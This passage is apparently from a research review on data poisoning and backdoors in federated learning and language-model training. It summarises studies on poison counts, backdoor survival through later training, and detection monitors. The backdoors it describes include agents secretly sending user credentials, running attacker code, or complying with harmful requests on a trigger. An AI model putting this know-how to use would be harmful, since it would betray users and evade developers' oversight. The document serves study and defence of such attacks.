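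A robust rule works only with the models that one client receives, so its error depends on the largest share of poisoned models that any honest client combines. In one test, nine honest clients formed a chain, and the poisoned client was connected to all of them. An honest client at the end of the chain combines three models, one of them poisoned, so the local share is a third although the overall share is a tenth. Because the error grows with the square of the share, it can be about 11 times as large as it would be with a local share of a tenth.

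In another test, all ten clients formed a chain, with the poisoned one separating the honest clients into two groups. A rule that rejects the poisoned client's model also cuts the two groups off from each other. When every client held different classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate method in both tests, and several robust rules lost much of their accuracy. The robust rules did about as well as the weighted mean, or better, when clients had similar data.

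In the second test, the weighted mean works only because the poisoned client faithfully averages the models it receives and passes on the result. All information between the two groups goes through that client, so it could mislead both if it could falsify its model.

### What a trainer gains from honest computation

Forcing clients to compute correctly does little on its own. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, considered $f$ clients with entirely false data, without any limit on what those data contain. They proved that no method of training by gradients can guarantee an excess honest loss below the order of

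$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

where $G^2$ limits the differences among honest clients and $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss, as before. The trimmed mean with momentum reaches the same order against clients that may send anything at all. In the worst case, then, honest computation improves the guarantee by no more than a constant factor. The proof is another two-worlds argument, in which the attackers simply hold data centred on a different point, as honest clients with unusual data might.

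This is consistent with the results for false labels, which assume a limit on how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest mean. Honest computation is useful mainly because it lets a trainer enforce such limits. A program that provably ran on a client's data can also check that every feature and label lies in a permitted range, which rules out examples like (−9, −46). If the client must commit to its dataset before training starts, it cannot craft new images for each step, which the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues requires. If someone the trainer trusts supplied the images and clients only labelled them, the plain mean is worth considering for clients with very different data, and it is compatible with secure aggregation.

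It also matters where the false examples are. Suppose that, besides the $f$ fully poisoned clients, every client has $b$ false examples among its $m$. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the best achievable error is then of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients within one client's data. If clients differ more from one another than the examples within each client do, a given number of false examples can do more harm in a few clients than spread evenly over all of them. A trainer in that position should put more effort into checking who the clients are than into removing a few bad examples from each.

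Honest computation also prevents a client from enlarging a backdoored update, but clipping does this without special hardware. Neither measure removes the examples that contain the trigger, and a client can train on them while following the protocol exactly.

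## Whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of examples

Experiments since 2025 suggest that backdoors with a rare trigger depend mainly on the number of examples an attacker supplies, rather than their share of the data, although that number varies a great deal with the behaviour the attacker wants. If backdoors required a share, large datasets would offer some protection. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a trillion words of training text would have to write a billion words, and ten times as many if the trainer collected ten times as much text. Most guarantees against bad data assume that attackers supply at most a certain fraction of it, but the certificates from voting count single examples.

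### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, to vary the clean data without changing the model. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

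The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining, by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was nearly the same even though the share differed by a factor of about 22. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

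Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Concentrating many of them in one training step made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps. Whether they poisoned the model a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end made little difference when the learning rate was the same.

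### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning, and larger ones

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of example conversations, often written by contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A formula they fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate as

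$$0.86\,N^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. If the share were decisive, the second figure would be about 3,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised that number from 20 to 90.

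More complicated behaviour can require many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. Their backdoor made it send the user's credentials to an outsider once the date reached a certain year, without mentioning this in its reply. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Runs commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

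Near that threshold, success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with five of 36 otherwise.

These runs are weaker evidence for a constant number of poisoned examples than those of Souly and colleagues, because the clean data varied only fourfold instead of a hundredfold. The attacker in *SilentCall* is also the model's publisher, who can add as many as needed. A contractor who writes 200 conversations would fall short of the threshold.

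### What later training removes

An attacker who publishes web pages can poison only the pretraining data, so the backdoor must survive everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training of this kind almost eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot count on choosing such examples.

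Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned text. They then gave the models a complete course of clean agent training, with example conversations, comparisons between good and bad replies, and automatically marked practice on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

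| Parameters | File path, single attempt | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples explains the increase. The larger models evidently learned the association better or retained more of it. These figures are averages of three runs that differed widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-attempt rate for the file path ranged from 24% to 84%.

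In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs with only 250 poisoned documents. This does not refute Souly and colleagues' result, partly because Hu and colleagues' documents had only about 200 tokens each, an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' documents. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document run contained roughly as much poisoned text as 250 of the longer documents. In that run, which used a model with 4 billion parameters, the rare string triggered the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts.

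Their runs with 50,000 documents fit neither hypothesis. The rare string's 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, although the poisoned share fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain the pattern. The study shows that a backdoor can survive clean training at a poisoned share of 0.1%, but not how many documents an attacker needs. It also cites Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues report in their appendix that their backdoors mostly did not.

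### Damage to general quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing gibberish or unprompted changes of language. They compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

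$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

With $a=1$, halving the poisoned share halves the damage, and with $a=2$, it reduces the damage to a quarter. In the experiments, $a$ was not a whole number, and both $a$ and $C$ changed with model size and during training.

A calculation shows why one might expect $a=2$. Suppose that in honest text two words each follow a certain phrase half the time. If 1% of the phrase's occurrences are false and always use the first word, a well-trained model gives that word a probability of 50.5%. With 10% false occurrences, it gives 55%. The error is ten times as large, but the extra loss on honest text is about 100 times as large, because near its minimum the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Halder and colleagues proved that smooth problems of this kind generally have an exponent of 2.

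They attribute the other exponents to rare material that a model learns slowly. Training stops before the model has learned all of it, and poison has the most influence on the parts the model has not finished learning. This explanation holds in a simplified model that they solved exactly, but they describe its application to language models as a hypothesis. The measurements alone also cannot show that the share matters rather than the number of poisoned examples, because for models of one size at one point in training, doubling the share doubles the number too. The argument that the share matters comes from the theory, in which a model trained for long enough depends only on the proportions of its data.

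### Shifted opinions

Propaganda is harder to classify because it has no trigger but concerns only a narrow subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether propaganda in web page comments could get into training data. Of the 181,857 pages they scanned, 3.4% had comments. They replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, not on the live sites, and applied the filters that developers of an open dataset use. Text extraction preserved 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

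At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have a comment section, to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues compare these 250 comments with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than 250 documents of 1,680 tokens.

They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Clean models chose the favoured name in 51% to 57% of test questions. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share, before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens.

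| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues report their results by the share of data that was poisoned, but before instruction tuning the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift much better. Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, although the shares differed tenfold.

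Instruction tuning then removed more of the shift from larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The difference may arise because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about cars and vaccines, whereas no clean example contains a backdoor's trigger. The largest model in the propaganda study was smaller than the middle one in the backdoor study, so the two trends may not continue.

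### Why a rare trigger needs so few examples

In the calculation with two words, the model learns from both false and honest occurrences, so if the trainer collects twice as much honest text, an attacker needs twice as much poison to keep the model at 55%. If a trigger never occurs in honest text, the attacker supplies every example of it, whether the whole dataset has a billion tokens or a trillion. The attacker then only needs to supply enough examples for the model to learn the rule. Clean text can still interfere, because each training step changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. This would explain the slow decay under further training.

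If the lethal dose conjecture is right, no method can withstand much poison on a very rare input, however large the dataset is.

Opinions about Boeing and Airbus are an intermediate case. The web contains plenty of text about both companies, but the clean models had almost no preference between them, so the poisoned examples had little to overcome. An attacker would probably need a substantial share of the data to change a model's answer to a question that honest text covers often and consistently, such as whether smoking is harmful.

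Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived part of this contrast mathematically. They studied a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, while an attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels. To first order in $\pi$, accuracy on clean inputs does not change, so ordinary tests barely register the attack. For the backdoor to work, the trigger must be about as strong as

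$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

The first rule applies to models whose internal features are fixed, and the second to models that learn features, as neural networks do. If the attacker's share of the data falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong under the first rule and about three times as strong under the second. In experiments with small networks on images, learning features also reduced the strength needed.

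The theory supports the view that diluting poisoned examples with clean data gives weak protection, but it does not predict that an attacker needs a fixed number of examples. It assumes unlimited data, so it can measure poison only as a share of the data, and a smaller share always requires a stronger trigger.

### Rare inputs in federated learning

A similar argument applies to federated clients. Suppose that changing a model in one particular direction affects only a rare input, so honest updates contain nothing in that direction. The server clips every update to length $\tau$ and averages $n$ of them per round. A malicious client that pushes only in this direction moves the model by $\tau/n$ each time it takes part. To move it by a distance $d$, attackers need

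$$\frac{d\,n}{\tau}$$

appearances in total. Larger rounds raise this number, but a larger population or a longer training run does not.

If the server provides differential privacy by adding noise with a standard deviation of $\tau$ to the sum in every round, the total noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 3,000 rounds, it equals the effect of about 55 malicious appearances, because $\sqrt{3{,}000}\approx 55$. A Gboard run of that length with 6,500 phones per round has 19.5 million appearances. The number of malicious appearances an attacker needs therefore grows with the length of training, but much more slowly than the amount of data. Real attacks would be harder, since honest updates are rarely exactly zero in the direction the attacker wants.

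Taking the median of the clients' updates would stop this push, because most clients send zero in that direction, but for the same reason it would discard what an honest client learned from rare data.

Existing experiments are consistent with this but don't test it. Attacks on rare inputs held up best in the RoFL experiments and in Chen and colleagues' tests on hospital records. But Chen and colleagues always used 100 clients, so the number of attackers and their share rose together. Separating the two would require adding honest clients while keeping the number of appearances by malicious clients fixed.

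### Poisoned ratings

Developers also train chatbots on ratings. People compare two replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier attacks in which poisoned ratings alone created a trigger that made a model comply with any harmful request.

Rare triggers have the same advantage here, because no honest rater contradicts a false rating on a prompt that only attackers use. But a rater can include a trigger only by writing the prompt, which users can do and annotators who receive prompts from the developer cannot. The backdoor must also pass from the reward model to the chatbot. If the trigger never appears in the prompts used to train the chatbot, the reward model never rewards the chatbot for the planted behaviour.

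When false ratings don't depend on a trigger, honest ratings of similar replies counteract them. If 5% of users always reward flattery, their influence depends mainly on how the other 95% rate the same kinds of replies, so it makes sense to measure the attack as a share of the data.

Nobody has established whether the number of poisoned ratings needed to plant a triggered backdoor stays constant as the number of honest ratings grows. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned ratings did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Their own fine-tuning experiments used written replies instead of ratings.

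### What detection can and cannot do

Standard tests of ability do not reveal these backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues found that alignment tests also failed to distinguish poisoned agents from harmless ones.

Filtering the training data makes an attack harder but has to be very thorough. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to place 2,500, which is still a tiny part of the web. Filters also work better on some kinds of poison than others. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the data, a step some developers already use, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

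Monitoring an agent's actions can catch a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every command and a language model then checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies the suspicious ones. It caught every malicious command in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would mean about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands daily. All the malicious commands were copies of one, so the test is little evidence that the monitor would catch others. The monitor also doesn't protect against a backdoor that only changes what a chatbot writes.

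Two of their other methods examine the model itself. One samples its output with unusually high randomness, which can bring out the planted behaviour without the trigger. The other compares its parameters with those of a harmless model trained in the same way. A company that hosts models could make this comparison, but an ordinary user could not.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model for others can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the randomness used in training or the finished parameters. It therefore does not cover a client or web author who only supplies examples.

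In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. If a model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result.

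The theorem concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually has none until something has gone wrong. The proof also excludes attackers who use a secret key to design training inputs that differ from the inputs they later use. So a backdoor planted through data may go unnoticed for years, but the kind of secret that protects a digital signature cannot protect it.

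*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most tests of defences poison 5% of the data or less, which suits an outsider who has to avoid notice. A defence that passes those tests may still fail against a dishonest developer, who can poison most or all of the data.

### An experiment for frontier models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and read 260 billion tokens. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.000004% of those tokens. No published result shows whether a backdoor would form at that share and survive the developer's later training. Hu and colleagues call the effect of scale on survival the most consequential open question.

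To find out whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of examples, a frontier developer would have to vary model size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents independently. The poisoned documents should have a fixed length, since differences in length make the existing studies hard to compare. Every model should go through the developer's full later training before anyone measures the backdoor. Each combination would need several runs, because identical set-ups have given very different results. The planted behaviours could be harmless, such as a change of language, but at least one should be an action by an agent. The developer would never release the models.

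The decisive comparison would keep the model and the poisoned documents the same but use ten times as much clean text. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the attack's success rate should barely change. If the attacker needs a share of the data, the rate should fall sharply and recover only when the number of poisoned documents also grows tenfold. The developer could save compute by starting from a saved copy of a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, adding the poisoned documents, and then finishing its training.
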